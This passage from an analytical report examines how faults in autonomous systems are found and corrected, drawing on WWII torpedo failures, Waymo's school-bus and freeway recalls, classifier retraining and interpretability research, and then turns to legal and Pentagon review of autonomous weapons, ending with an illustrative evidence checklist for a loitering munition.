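Duds rise from 12 to 60 even though the contact mechanism is unchanged, because more torpedoes now get far enough to test it. To judge a correction, analysts should therefore count how many weapons reached each stage as well as how many failed there.

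The real navy went through much the same sequence. In April 1943 the submarine Tunney fired ten torpedoes at three Japanese aircraft carriers at short range. Seven would have hit, but they exploded early. The navy ordered crews to switch off the magnetic sensor on 24 June 1943, and found only after that that the contact mechanism was faulty too. Lockwood's men tested it by dropping warheads and firing torpedoes at cliffs, and found that a perfectly square hit was more likely to fail than a glancing one. Captains aimed for glancing hits until a proper correction was ready. The Mark 14 became very reliable by early 1944, about two years after the first complaints, although the navy never fully cured the torpedo's tendency to run in circles.

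The Naval Submarine League explains that the Mark 6 exploder's magnetic failures masked two other problems, torpedoes that ran too deep and duds. A captain who heard no explosion could blame the magnetic sensor, whatever the cause.

Fear of blame also made the evidence less reliable. The navy had removed some captains for supposed incompetence. Nearly all the captains who suspected the magnetic sensor was faulty asked to switch it off, and the navy refused. Some disabled it anyway, then exaggerated the size of their targets in their reports to explain why they had used so many torpedoes. Analysts reading those reports would have drawn the wrong conclusions about both the sensor and the torpedo's effect on a ship.

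Correcting a weapon before finding the cause of its failures can make it less reliable, as happened with the Mark 13 aerial torpedo. Its parts often broke when it hit the water, so the navy told pilots to fly lower and slower. Tests after the Battle of Midway showed that the angle of entry mattered more than speed or height. Torpedoes dropped low and slow landed flat, which damaged them more. Flying this way also made the aircraft easier to shoot down.

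### Replaying a software fault

Engineers can often reproduce a software fault at a desk, whereas Lockwood needed submarines, nets and cliffs to reproduce the torpedo faults. Suppose a drone mistook a bus for a missile launcher and attacked it, but transmitted its camera images before impact. Engineers can feed those images to a copy of the same software and watch it make the same mistake. They can then edit the images one change at a time, such as by removing luggage from the roof, raising the sun or turning the bus around, to see which changes affect the result. They can repeat this as often as they like without destroying the original recording, whereas a soldier who cleans a jammed rifle may destroy the evidence of why it jammed.

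Replaying works only if the army kept the images and the exact version of the software. Some faults also depend on details that nobody recorded, such as which of two messages arrived first. A recording contains only the images captured while the old software was flying the drone. If a corrected version would have turned left instead of right, the rest of the recording no longer matches what the camera would have captured, so engineers need a simulator to generate those images. This matters less for a classifier, which only labels the images it receives.

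Software corrections can also reach a fleet much faster than new parts. The Army had to replace metal parts to give old M16s a chrome-lined chamber. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, corrected one fault in 3,067 cars in 12 days by sending them new software. Armies may not be able to update weapons that quickly in a war, because radio links may be jammed and drones may be packed away in depots. The corrected Patriot software, for example, reached Dhahran a day too late.

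### A software change that created a fault

The fault that Waymo corrected came from one of its own updates. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, explains how this happened.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo produced a new version of the software that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way. The old feature then made the car move, so it drove past the bus while the bus's red lights were flashing and children might have been crossing. The feature had been there for some time without causing this behaviour, and a reviewer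 who read only the new prediction code could easily have missed how the two would interact.

Most cars received the update in mid-September. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers identified the cause in October. The correction reached the last car on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. Correcting the Mark 14 took far longer. The cars hit no one but received 12 citations.

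Engineers try to catch such side effects with regression testing, which means running each new version on every case that earlier versions handled correctly. For the taxis, the tests would have to include cases where the right action was to keep waiting. A drone's tests should likewise include many vehicles that it must leave alone, not just the bus that prompted the latest correction.

Programmers need more of this testing when they change code more quickly. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes American rules that took effect in September 2026. The rules treat code written by AI as "unverified input" and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. Programmers must also record the models, versions and important datasets they used to write or test the software. These records would help an investigator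 work out when a fault entered a weapon. Human approval is less likely to catch an interaction like the one in Waymo's cars, because each change may look sensible on its own.

### Retraining a classifier

Programmers can sometimes correct ordinary code by changing one line. Engineers usually correct a classifier by training it on more examples, which adjusts many of its internal numbers at once. Because those numbers also determine how it labels other objects, retraining can make it mislabel objects that it used to get right.

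Suppose an army's drones miss too many launchers hidden under netting. Engineers add thousands of pictures of covered launchers and retrain the classifier, then run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 vehicles.

| Type of error | Old version | Errors corrected | New errors | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a launcher | 250 | 170 | 10 | 90 |
| Labels a civilian vehicle as a launcher | 50 | 10 | 70 | 110 |
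| All errors | 300 | 180 | 80 | 200 |

The errors that could lead to an attack on civilians more than double, from 50 to 110, even though total errors fall by a third, from 3% to 2%. The classifier is now more likely to label anything covered in cloth as a launcher, including a lorry with a tarpaulin or a bus with luggage under a sheet. A manager who read only the bottom row would miss this change and approve the new version.

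The column of new errors is easy to overlook because engineers can find these errors only by comparing the versions vehicle by vehicle, not by reading two separate test reports giving 3% and 2%. The comparison is also statistically powerful because it focuses on the cases where the versions differ. Among civilian vehicles there are 80 such cases, and the retrained version did better in 10 and worse in 70. If retraining were equally likely to help or harm, a split that uneven would occur by chance less than once in a billion tests.

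Over several months, the crew may have learned that they could trust the old version with covered lorries, but the new version is wrong about those vehicles. It would be better to tell them which kinds of vehicle the drone now handles worse, and not only that the software has improved.

Engineers can reduce the damage by including old examples in the new training and by rejecting any version that misclassifies a vehicle on a fixed list of test cases. Raising the score that the classifier must give before the drone attacks would also prevent some attacks on civilian vehicles, but the drone would miss more launchers. The fixed list gradually becomes less useful, because engineers who keep adjusting the classifier until it passes may end up with one that handles the lorries on the list well and others badly. They therefore need fresh examples for the final check.

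### How far engineers can trace a classifier's mistake

Engineers can't trace a classifier's mistake to a line of code as they can with rule-based software, so they have to look for the cause in other ways.

The simplest way to find out why a weapon's classifier mislabels something is to change the input. Suppose that engineers have 200 photographs of buses with bare roofs, and the classifier labels two of them as launchers. When the engineers add luggage to the roofs, it labels 50 as launchers, and when they replace the luggage with plain grey boxes of the same size, it still labels 48 as launchers. The classifier is therefore probably reacting to the raised outline and not to the luggage itself. Training it on more pictures of buses carrying suitcases might leave the weapon just as likely to attack a bus with a bicycle rack. The experiment doesn't explain what happens inside the network,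 but engineers may learn enough from it to choose better training pictures and to warn crews in the meantime.

Researchers have also tried to explain what happens inside AI systems, mostly language models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them down into components and describing how these produce behaviour, but that this has proved difficult. The team now concentrates on safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, including finding the causes of particular incidents and monitoring models for signs of trouble. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic uses some of them in its monitors, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Google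 DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from complete explanations a year earlier, according to Smith (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

A cause may also lie in the training data. In September 2026 the research institute Ai2 reported that the company Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour in a language model to individual training examples and tested targeted corrections. Goodfire could do this because Ai2 had opened this entire stage of training to inspection. An army that buys a classifier without its training data, or without records of what went into each version, could not do the same.

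A convincing explanation can still be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. Several common methods of explaining neural networks also produce plausible results for untrained networks, whose internal numbers are random. The paper recommends testing each explanation against clear alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. An accident investigator could follow this advice by also running the method on an untrained network. If the method highlights the roof of the bus there too, the result does not show that the trained classifier relies on the roof.

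Results from language models may not carry over to a drone's classifier. The classifier is likely to be much smaller and has only a few possible labels, which should make some experiments easier. But it doesn't write out its reasoning, and tools built for language models may have no useful equivalent for it. For now, the best starting point is probably changing the picture and checking whether the label changes.

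### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars are the best-documented case of finding and correcting faults in machines that act on their own among the public. They use learned components to recognise objects, run shared software across a fleet and meet situations their designers did not foresee, though unlike autonomous weapons they don't choose targets.

Waymo's overall safety record is good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts that record with California's decision in November 2026 to bar the cars from freeways. In Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies that the cars had about 185 and that human drivers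 would have had about 1,026. With that many crashes, chance can't explain the gap, but it could still reflect an unfair choice of comparison. An independent study of about 50 million miles also favoured the cars, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

These figures are almost useless for judging how safely cars drive around school buses, because a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to the crash count, however dangerous the behaviour. An army could make the same mistake by judging a drone only by how many civilians it killed and overlooking attacks on civilians that missed.

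The school-bus correction did not end the problem either. The school district in Austin, Texas, complained that five violations took place after Waymo wrote on 5 November 2025 that updates were in place. Some of those cars might still have had the old software, since the update did not reach every car until 17 November, but that can't explain the later violations. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, the most recent only days old, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

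As with the torpedo, the same visible failure had more than one cause, and one of the January cases came from a remote worker's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the American accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. The car's system then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove on with the bus's stop arms still out. Someone watching from outside the car would have thought the update had failed, but the update did nothing to prevent wrong answers from remote workers.

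In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether the update had worked. Most of the violations had occurred after Waymo said it had installed the update, as Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports.

Waymo dealt with closed freeway lanes in a similar way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases in April and May 2026 in which Waymo's cars entered construction zones. Some drove past ramp closure signs. In San Francisco, seven drove between the cones in one day because the software failed to recognise the zone or gave more weight to avoiding another hazard. Waymo took the cars off freeways, updated the software, and began returning the cars to freeways on 25 June. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote workers help more.

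*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars soon had further problems, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars but still had no final correction, so it kept them off freeways. A second recall on the same day concerned how the cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. One car had followed an officer's signals, but then something blocked its view of the officer and it was involved in a collision. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

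In both the school-bus fault and the freeway fault, the software sometimes gave one safety rule priority over another that mattered more at that moment. The drone has similar rules, such as avoiding enemy fire, staying inside its permitted area and aborting on command. Engineers who strengthen one of these rules should test what happens when it conflicts with each of the others.

When Waymo's cars drove into flooded roads, the company restricted them in bad weather and updated their maps while it worked on a proper correction (NHTSA, 2026). These temporary measures are useful because they did not depend on a complete explanation of the fault. An army could likewise forbid its drones to attack in towns, or in low sun, as soon as it suspected a fault in those conditions. The drones would be less useful, but commanders wouldn't have to wait for engineers to understand the classifier before acting.

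In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, engineering professor Cummings (2026) expects AI in weapons to have many of the same problems as self-driving cars, including poor handling of uncertainty and hidden ways of failing. She concludes that real-world testing is essential for finding such failures and that relying on simulation alone could be catastrophic. She calls for physical test ranges and shared testing procedures. Waymo's experience supports her point about hidden failures, since several appeared only after its cars were carrying passengers. It also suggests that test ranges will not be enough, because testers have to think of including situations such as an encounter with a school bus, a traffic officer or a row of cones.

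### Why correction is harder in war

An army will have much less experience to learn from than Waymo, which gives more than half a million rides a week and so finds out much sooner whether a correction has worked. Suppose an army's drones make ten attacks a week and a fault causes one wrong attack in 500. The fault would appear about once in 50 weeks. After a correction, the army would need 1,500 attacks without that failure, or nearly three years of fighting, for good evidence from the field that the rate had fallen. It will therefore have to depend more on replayed recordings and deliberate trials.

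Finding out what happened is also harder with weapons than with cars. The school buses in Austin carried cameras that filmed the cars passing them, but after an air strike, the people who know most about the target may be dead or on the other side of the front. Cox notes that at the Battle of the Coral Sea, American airmen mistook bombs that had landed near a ship for torpedo hits, so the torpedoes seemed to work better than they did. But the navy eventually confirmed the Mark 14's premature explosions, partly by decoding Japanese radio messages. An army investigating its drones may similarly need intercepted messages, satellite pictures, and reports from journalists or aid workers.

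Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking an army's account of a failure. Because Waymo has to file recall reports, a school district can compare the company's account with footage from the district's own cameras. Armies have good reasons not to publish the conditions in which their weapons fail, since an enemy would use the information. But secrecy also protects officials who would rather not investigate. The M16 inquiry began because soldiers could write home about rifles that jammed. A drone's crew may not know that its classifier has a fault, and the people it attacks have no representative in Congress to complain to. An independent investigator with access to secret records could replace part of that outside pressure.

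Finally, an enemy can keep creating new causes of failure. Suppose an army needs eight weeks to correct a weakness, about as long as Waymo took with the school buses, and the enemy invents a new decoy that works every four weeks. On average, two decoys would be working at any time. Cutting the correction time to two weeks would reduce the drones' exposure to about half the time, but would also leave less time to check for new errors. The army could use the quicker process for restrictions, such as forbidding attacks near a known decoy, and take longer over retraining.

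Most public information about recent uncrewed weapons comes from journalists. In August 2025, Reuters reported that a drone boat had stalled in an American navy test off California, and that a second boat had hit it and vaulted over its deck. In an earlier test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and separate autonomy software. The Pentagon paused a contract with one software supplier. That November, The Wall Street Journal reported that in 2024 Ukrainian soldiers had stopped using the Altius, an attack drone made by the American company Anduril, because the drones crashed and missed their targets.

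None of these accounts describes a weapon that chose the wrong target by itself, so they are not evidence of how often classifiers make that mistake. They also give far less detail about corrections than Waymo's recall reports, which give the version of the software that passed school buses, the change that caused it to do so, and the dates between which Waymo sent the correction to its cars. Pausing a contract may have been a reasonable response to the problem with the boats, but the next crew to tow one can't learn from the pause whether it could still accelerate.

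## Deciding whether an autonomous weapon may be fielded

Before a military fields a weapon, lawyers have to decide whether troops could use it lawfully, and officials have to decide whether it is safe and effective enough. For an autonomous weapon, both decisions depend heavily on evidence about how it fails.

### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the results. The United States has not joined the treaty, but its own policy requires similar reviews.

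Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, as one bans lasers designed to blind people, and whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering. They also check whether troops can direct it at a particular military target and limit its effects. If troops can't do both, the weapon is indiscriminate by nature and unlawful everywhere.

A lawyer can review a rifle without knowing how often it jams, because a bullet goes roughly where the soldier points the rifle. To review an autonomous weapon, the lawyer needs to know how often it mistakes other things for its targets, which depends on where the army uses it. In the earlier example, where launchers were common, nearly all the vehicles that a 99% accurate classifier picked out were launchers, but where they were rare, only about one in eleven were. A lawyer could reasonably approve the same drone for use where launchers are common and reject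 it where they are rare.

The law sets no failure rate above which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal, expected use, so they need to know where the army plans to use it and whether the tests matched those conditions. A reviewer who relied on British acceptance tests of the M85 bomblet would have expected fewer than 1% to be duds, far below the rate at the sites measured in Lebanon. Lawyers can't be expected to spot an unrealistic test by themselves, so engineers should take part in the review.

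The International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if a modification changes how it functions. New software can do this without visibly changing the weapon. In the earlier example, retraining cut total errors by a third but more than doubled the errors that could lead to attacks on civilians. That version should go back to the lawyers. Reviewing every weekly update in full would be impractical, so reviewers could set limits in advance, such as a maximum error rate for civilian vehicles, and re-examine only versions that exceed them.

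Moving an unchanged drone from the desert to a town is harder to classify, because the drone is not obviously a new weapon. The commander has a separate duty to take all feasible precautions in each attack. The original review would be safer if it stated where the approval applies, so that moving the drone elsewhere requires a new review.

### The American directive

The Department of Defense adds a policy review to the legal one. Under Directive 3000.09, three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

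Before development, the officials mainly examine designs and plans. They check that commanders will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that the weapon will keep to the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. There must also be a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

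Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, testers must have assessed it in realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have suitable training and controls they understand. Someone must also be monitoring changes in the surroundings, the data and the way troops use the weapon.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets out the testing and analysis required before an autonomous weapon is fielded, and much of it comes from conventional practice. The conventional methods include hardware tests, realistic trials and Military Standard 882E, under which engineers rank hazards by severity and probability. The directive adds analysis of unexpected behaviour that emerges when parts interact, and tests after software changes to make sure that critical safety features still work.

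It requires tests to provide "sufficient confidence", to a standard that depends on how much harm a wrong attack could do, but it does not set a pass mark. The under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. This flexibility makes sense, because a weapon for use in a city needs a stricter standard than one for the open sea. But if nobody sets an acceptable failure rate before testing, officials under pressure can accept whatever rate the testers find.

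Some weapons must be tested but are exempt from the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. A Patriot battery guarding a base would be exempt whether its crew approved each shot or only supervised, even though Patriot batteries were involved in the 2003 shootdowns.

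In urgent cases the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, which Human Rights Watch considers a significant loophole. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules, but a weapon needed that urgently is unlikely to have had much testing. Human Rights Watch also cites a department spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the directive was issued, that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has said little since about how it applies the policy or to which weapons. So outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a dangerous weapon.

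A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Officials have to judge whether the differences are that large. When only the surroundings change, the directive relies on monitoring to show when the weapon needs more tests.

### The manual on operational testing

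Operational testing means trying a weapon with the kind of troops who will use it, in conditions like those they will face. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) gives procedures for systems that use AI or act autonomously. As with conventional weapons, test organisations evaluate the whole system, including its users. They may combine live trials with the manufacturer's data, earlier government tests and simulations that have passed a formal check.

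The most useful addition is a rule that testers keep a dataset to themselves. Developers use one dataset to train the model and another to tune it, and they share a third with the testers. The testers' own dataset must have no examples in common with those three, and it must include some examples unlike those used in training.

Keeping this dataset secret matters because a developer with enough attempts can pass a test by luck. Suppose a classifier passes if it makes no more than five errors on 500 vehicles, a limit of 1%. A version whose true error rate is 2% has about a 7% chance of passing. If the developer submits 20 such versions, and their errors are unrelated, there is about a 74% chance that at least one will pass. Testers can reduce this risk by limiting the number of attempts or by using new examples each time. The manual allows for the secret dataset to grow, but it does not limit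 attempts.

Testers also have to define what makes a test adequate. They might measure how much the test data differ from the training data, or how well combinations of features in the data match those in the place of use. Such measures should reveal when a drone meant for snowy terrain was tested only on desert pictures, but they would miss the problem with luggage on bus roofs unless someone had thought to record what was on the roofs.

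The manual requires the programme manager to give testers access to the training data and the technical details of the model. After fielding, testers have to support drift monitoring, automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version if the new one causes problems.

The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The Department of Defense plans to add them when test procedures mature. The directive still requires testing for a drone that learned its search tactics by reinforcement learning, but testers would have no procedures written for it. Officials should treat the lack of procedures as a reason to limit such a drone more tightly.

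### The guidebook on developmental testing

Developmental testing takes place while engineers can still change the design fairly easily. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers methods for this testing but does not require programmes to use them. It covers military systems that act physically on their own but not decision aids that only advise people, so it would not apply to software that proposes targets to an officer.

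Many of its methods are familiar from conventional engineering, such as simulation, deliberate testing of failure paths and curves showing how performance improves during development. It also includes STPA, which starts from unsafe actions instead of broken parts, and formal verification. Three other methods affect what evidence an official might accept:

- An assurance case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks this claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so a reviewer can see which claims depend on assumptions.
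- Runtime assurance uses a simpler, trusted component to monitor a complex one and take over if it goes outside safe limits. Engineers can test the simple part thoroughly even if they can't explain the complex one.
- Task-based certification approves a system for particular tasks, much as a driving licence covers particular vehicles. A drone could qualify to attack launchers in open country without qualifying to work near towns.

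An assurance case can be persuasive but wrong, because the people who write it usually want the weapon approved. One remedy is to pay a separate team to look for the claim with the weakest evidence.

### Changes in 2026

The White House memorandum's deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026, apparently without a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to apply. The memorandum also ordered annual reviews of the directive, which had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS. The manual and guidebook may change too, because the memorandum called for standard methods of testing national security AI within 120 days and directed agencies to bring their other guidance into line.

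Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, considers 90 days enough for modest changes but not for a sweeping overhaul, Breaking Defense reports. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision sped up fielding or compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). Congress may add its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a detailed Senate draft and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon.

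The department is also reorganising how it buys these weapons. In July, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin work by 1 October 2027. The command's approved mission statement, quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems rapidly, with no mention of testing.

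A single command could combine failure reports from the army, navy and air force, giving testers a much larger sample than any one service has. But the people responsible for delivering drones quickly should not also decide whether the drones have passed their tests. The 2023 directive gives testing duties to the military services, defence agencies and Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment. If the new command will also buy weapons, the updated directive should give it the same duties.

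In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office had published the AI manual five months earlier. Secret datasets, drift monitoring and repeated tests need specialists, and the number of weapons to test is growing. With so few staff, the office may check that programmes have written the right documents without examining the evidence in them.

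### Whether existing safety practice is adequate

In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, Hall (2017), then an analyst for the Joint Staff, thinks the existing approval system needs only minor modification and that current autonomous weapons raise "few new legal or policy issues". As Hall describes it, the organisation that wants a weapon must first weigh its hazards against its benefits and assess its legality. Specialists then review its safety for joint use, with initial assurance due before full engineering development starts. The weapon must also meet measurable performance thresholds. If it misses a safety threshold, officials can withdraw their support or reconsider the programme.

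Conventional practice makes some provision for autonomy. Military Standard 882E classifies software by how much control it has over dangerous hardware, and the highest category covers software that acts without anyone being able to intervene safely. If such software could kill someone, engineers must analyse its requirements, design and code, and test its safety functions in depth. This works well for rule-based software, but engineers can inspect every line of a classifier's code and still not know which buses it will mistake for launchers.

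Hall also acknowledges that operators find it increasingly hard to predict how a system will perform against an adaptive enemy. The thresholds he discusses do not solve this, because a drone could meet all of them and still attack buses. His sample measures include tracking a target within two minutes and passing on data within ten seconds. The three requirements he would make mandatory concern protecting people from hostile action, surviving attack and exchanging data.

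Later official statements also present the system as basically sound. A Department of Defense article quotes an official who called the 2023 update to the directive "a clarification, not a major change". But the department's testers have since described the difficulty more frankly. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that when nobody can inspect how a component works, its performance in untested scenarios is unknown. The manual says AI models depend on their surroundings in ways that are hard to anticipate.

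These admissions support the main objection to approval: officials may be certifying a weapon whose behaviour testing can't establish. Wallach concluded that states should broadly prohibit such weapons. The objection is strong against a general approval to attack launchers anywhere, but much weaker against approval for a drone with one small warhead, in open country, for five minutes at a time. Testers can sample those conditions, and the limits hold even if the classifier behaves strangely. Existing practice is a reasonable way to organise such a review, but it is inadequate if officials accept a completed process in place of evidence about wrong attacks.

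### Who answers for a failure

In *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official told NOTUS that responsibility for lawful use of AI "rests with the human operator and the chain of command". Software can't pay compensation or go to prison, so the official is right that people must bear responsibility. But the official also claimed that Directive 3000.09 keeps a human operator in the loop, when it explicitly allows weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The operator of such a weapon may know less about its faults than the people who built, tested and approved it. The guidebook notes that autonomy shifts responsibility for safety from users towards designers, developers and testers.

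Legal responsibility is clearest when someone ignored a known defect. If testers report that a drone attacks loaded buses and a commander sends it to a road full of them anyway, the commander may be guilty of a war crime, depending on what the commander knew and intended. Officials who hid the report could also face punishment, and the state would probably owe compensation. American manufacturers have some protection from lawsuits over the design of military equipment. Under a 1988 Supreme Court ruling, it applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A manufacturer who concealed the bus problem would lose this protection. It is less clear what counts as a precise specification for a classifier, since nobody can list every image it must label correctly.

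More often, people will have foreseen the type of error but not the particular case. Everyone involved should have known that the classifier would mislabel some unfamiliar vehicles, although nobody knew that roof luggage would confuse it. Criminal charges would be difficult because carelessness alone is usually not enough for a war crime. The state can still be liable if it did not take feasible precautions, such as testing the drone on local vehicles or keeping it away from towns.

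In 2004 the Eritrea–Ethiopia Claims Commission, which decided claims arising from the two countries' war of 1998 to 2000, held Eritrea liable for bombing civilians even though it did not believe Eritrea had meant to hit them. In June 1998 Eritrean aircraft had attacked the airport at Mekele in northern Ethiopia, but some of their cluster bombs hit a residential area and a school. The commission accepted that the aircraft's computers might have contained wrong target data, or that inexperienced pilots might have made mistakes. It held Eritrea liable anyway because two of three bombing runs had come nowhere near their targets, which indicated a lack of care, and because Eritrea had not done enough afterwards to prevent a repetition.

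The commission therefore did not need to identify the exact technical cause. By the same reasoning, a state whose drones repeatedly attacked buses could be liable even if no engineer could explain the attacks. One wrong attack in several thousand would be weaker evidence of carelessness. But the aircraft at Mekele had pilots, so another court might treat autonomous weapons differently.

If nobody could reasonably have foreseen even the type of error, and everyone took proper precautions, there may be no violation of the law and nobody to punish. The state can still choose to compensate the victims. Such cases should be rare, and an army should not be able to create more of them by avoiding tests. If it sends a drone into snow without testing it there, it can't reasonably call the resulting errors unforeseeable. After the first such accident, the error is a known defect, and anyone who keeps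 using the drone in the same conditions has much less excuse.

### An evidence checklist for a loitering munition

Suppose an army wants to field 200 loitering munitions for use against missile launchers. These drones search for a target and destroy themselves when they attack it. Each flies to a chosen area with its warhead locked, then arms it for five minutes. It attacks only if its classifier labels a vehicle as a launcher and a separate receiver detects a launcher's radio signal. Before testing, officials decide to accept no more than one wrong attack in 1,000 flights. In open country, a munition passes about 20 civilian vehicles while armed.

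| Question | Evidence | Invented result | What officials can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may it attack, and where? | Written description of targets and conditions, with a legal review | Lawyers approve open country only | The approval can't cover towns |
| How can it fail? | FMECA for the hardware and STPA for the decisions to attack and abort | A wrong attack needs errors in both the classifier and the receiver, except near a real launcher | Test each check, and both together |
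| How often does the classifier take a civilian vehicle for a launcher in open country? | 3,200 different vehicles that the developer has not seen | No errors | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| How often does it do so in towns? | 400 different vehicles | 14 errors | About 1 in 29 |
| How often does it do so in snow? | None | None | No approval for snow |
| How often does the receiver report a signal that is not there? | 60 separate trials near civilian vehicles | No errors | Fewer than 1 in 20 |
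| Does the complete munition work the same way? | 300 live flights with dummy warheads | No wrong attacks | Fewer than 1 wrong attack in 100 flights |
| Does the warhead lock after five minutes? | Proof of the locking code and 300 trials of the hardware | No failures | Fewer than 1 failure in 100 |
| Can an operator stop it? | 60 abort orders under jamming | 18 do not arrive | Do not rely on the abort order |
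| Who will notice if it gets worse? | Weekly label checks and a named officer who can ground the fleet | Both in place | Monitoring can start with the first flight |

The officials can now estimate the rate of wrong attacks in open country. With 95% confidence for each test, the classifier is wrong about no more than 0.094% of civilian vehicles, and the receiver gives a false signal near no more than 4.9% of them. If the two errors are unrelated, the limit for a flight is

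20 × 0.00094 × 0.049 ≈ 0.0009

or about one wrong attack in 1,100 flights, which just meets the requirement. Either test could have given too low a limit, so the officials can have only about 90% confidence in the combined figure.

The calculation leaves out civilian vehicles next to a real launcher, and only the classifier protects these vehicles. If a munition passes one on one flight in ten, these encounters add about 0.0001 wrong attacks per flight. That brings the total to just over one in 1,000 flights, so the munition now fails. If testers show the classifier another 800 vehicles and it makes no mistakes, the upper limit on the estimated rate of wrong attacks falls to about one in 1,250 flights and the munition passes.

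Officials should know that the live flights alone support an upper limit of one wrong attack in 100 flights, ten times the rate they were willing to accept. The case for a lower rate assumes that the classifier and receiver make unrelated errors, that the recorded vehicles resemble those the munition will meet, and that the estimate of 20 vehicles per flight is right. A sceptical reviewer should examine these assumptions first.

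The figures for towns are much worse. A munition that passes 200 civilian vehicles while armed, with a classifier error rate of 3.5% and false signals near 5% of vehicles, will make a wrong attack on about 30% of flights. The receiver would probably also do worse in towns, because they have more radio transmitters.

Even in open country, where the error rate is one wrong attack in 1,000 flights, there is an 18% chance of at least one wrong attack if the army uses all 200 munitions. The officials have to decide whether destroying the launchers justifies that risk. If they approve the munition, they should limit the approval to open country without snow and to the tested version of the software. They should also require a new review if the error rate rises, the enemy adopts a new launcher or decoy, or engineers retrain the classifier. A commander who wants to use the munition in a town would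 need to ask for a different weapon or for a version that has passed its tests in towns.

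## Setting limits on failure in treaties

Each government decides how often its own weapons may fail, but many have agreed on common limits for landmines and cluster munitions. The 1996 protocol on mines sets maximum failure rates, while the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions lists design features that a munition must have to be exempt from its ban. Diplomats could copy either approach for autonomous weapons, although both treaties deal mainly with explosives left behind after an attack, not with weapons that choose the wrong target.

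### Failure rates for mines

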